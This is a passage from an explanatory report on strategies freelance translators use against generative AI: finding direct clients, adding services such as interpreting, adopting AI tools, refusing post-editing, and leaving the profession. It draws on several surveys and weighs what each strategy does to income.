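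The advantage of having direct clients may also partly reflect which translators have them. Translators with rare skills and good contacts can attract direct clients more easily, and would probably earn more than average from agencies too. Direct clients are also not always loyal. One CIOL member who had worked for a major client for years now had to compete for the same work in a tender.

Direct clients pay more per word, but nobody has shown that switching to them protects a translator's income from AI. To show this, a study would have to follow translators before and after the switch, and include those who tried to find direct clients but found none.

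### Adding other services

British translators who were changing careers or diversifying mentioned language teaching, conference interpreting, copywriting, editing, retail and analysing language for AI developers. CIOL also lists coaching and work on the wording of apps and websites as growing roles.

A second service helps most if demand for it doesn't fall along with demand for translation. Writing and editing are obvious choices for translators, but language models can also do much of that work, and business writing and transcreation lost jobs on freelance platforms after ChatGPT's release.

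Interpreting has the best recent record, with revenue growing in 2025. But it requires different skills, and a translator who has worked alone at a desk for twenty years may not want to interpret in a hospital or be good at it. The evidence supports moving into services with healthy demand, not necessarily those closest to translation. No study in this field has yet tracked whether translators who diversified earned more than those who didn't.

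### Using AI

Improving their AI skills was the most common strategy among Mao and Zheng's interviewees, at 63.4%. Many thought they were competing more with colleagues who used AI well than with AI itself. One translator had used AI to add language pairs, and a manager of game translation had automated the whole process, from first draft to revision.

Translators elsewhere are more cautious. Of the linguists Acolad surveyed, 42% used AI tools every day and another 41% occasionally, but these tools included neural machine translation and translation memories. *Translators' trust and distrust in the times of GenAI*, a survey of 252 professionals by Rivas Ginel and Moorkens, found that trust in generative AI for the core tasks of translation was generally low. Confidentiality agreements also prevent some translators from using it at all.

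AI raises a translator's hourly income if she works faster and her clients keep paying the same rate. One of Mao and Zheng's interviewees lost this advantage when a client asked whether the translator had used AI and then paid less. Clients also cited AI's efficiency when negotiating with part-time translators. Not mentioning AI use may preserve the rate for a while, but it is risky if the contract requires disclosure, and competitors can use AI to work faster too.

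Mao and Zheng measured attitudes, not earnings, so their results can't show that AI skills protect income. AI skills may still be necessary to keep some clients, since several employers already required translators to use the employers' systems. In that case, a translator who learns to use AI keeps work she would otherwise lose, without earning more than before.

### Refusing post-editing

In the French survey of 2022, 57% of respondents refused post-editing because they found it uninteresting or badly paid. A third of the British respondents did no post-editing in 2024. Those who did more of it were less likely to think their pay was fair and more likely to feel that their work underused their skills.

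Refusing post-editing would not necessarily make translators better off. Those with more direct clients were less willing to do it and more satisfied with their pay, but they may have been able to refuse because they had better work. Most freelancers in Penet and colleagues' survey felt they had little or no power to negotiate higher rates, and agencies may react badly to a refusal.

Whether a translator loses money by refusing post-editing work depends on how much of that time she can fill with translation. If she earns €30 an hour from post-editing and €40 from translating, she needs seven and a half hours of translation to replace the income from ten hours of post-editing. If she finds only five hours, she earns €100 less. She may still prefer the free time, or use it to look for better clients.

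Refusing post-editing work becomes more attractive as the rate for it falls. One CIOL member's main agency had halved its rate a year earlier and was asking for another cut. At some point the work pays less than almost any other job, and a translator loses little by turning it down. There is no evidence on how the incomes of translators who refuse change over time. Some translators refuse AI altogether for environmental, copyright or quality reasons.

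### Leaving

In Penet and colleagues' survey, 87% of translators thought that another job requiring a similar level of education would pay better. The median graduate salary suggests they may be right, and employees usually also get paid holidays and pension contributions. But a 55-year-old who has been self-employed for decades may not get a typical graduate job, and taking a salaried job means giving up the flexible hours that many translators value.

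Some of the alternatives to translation are also uncertain. A translator who becomes a copywriter competes with much the same software, while retail work has more regular hours but often pays poorly.

Leaving the profession may well be the best financial decision for some translators, particularly younger ones with skills that other employers want. Surveys rarely reach translators who have left, so the evidence can't show how many people this is true of. Penet and colleagues call for research on how many translators leave and why. The research would also need to cover what they earn afterwards.

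Translators can also leave the profession gradually. In the same British survey, 30 of the 216 respondents translated part-time alongside another job, which makes low offers easier to refuse.
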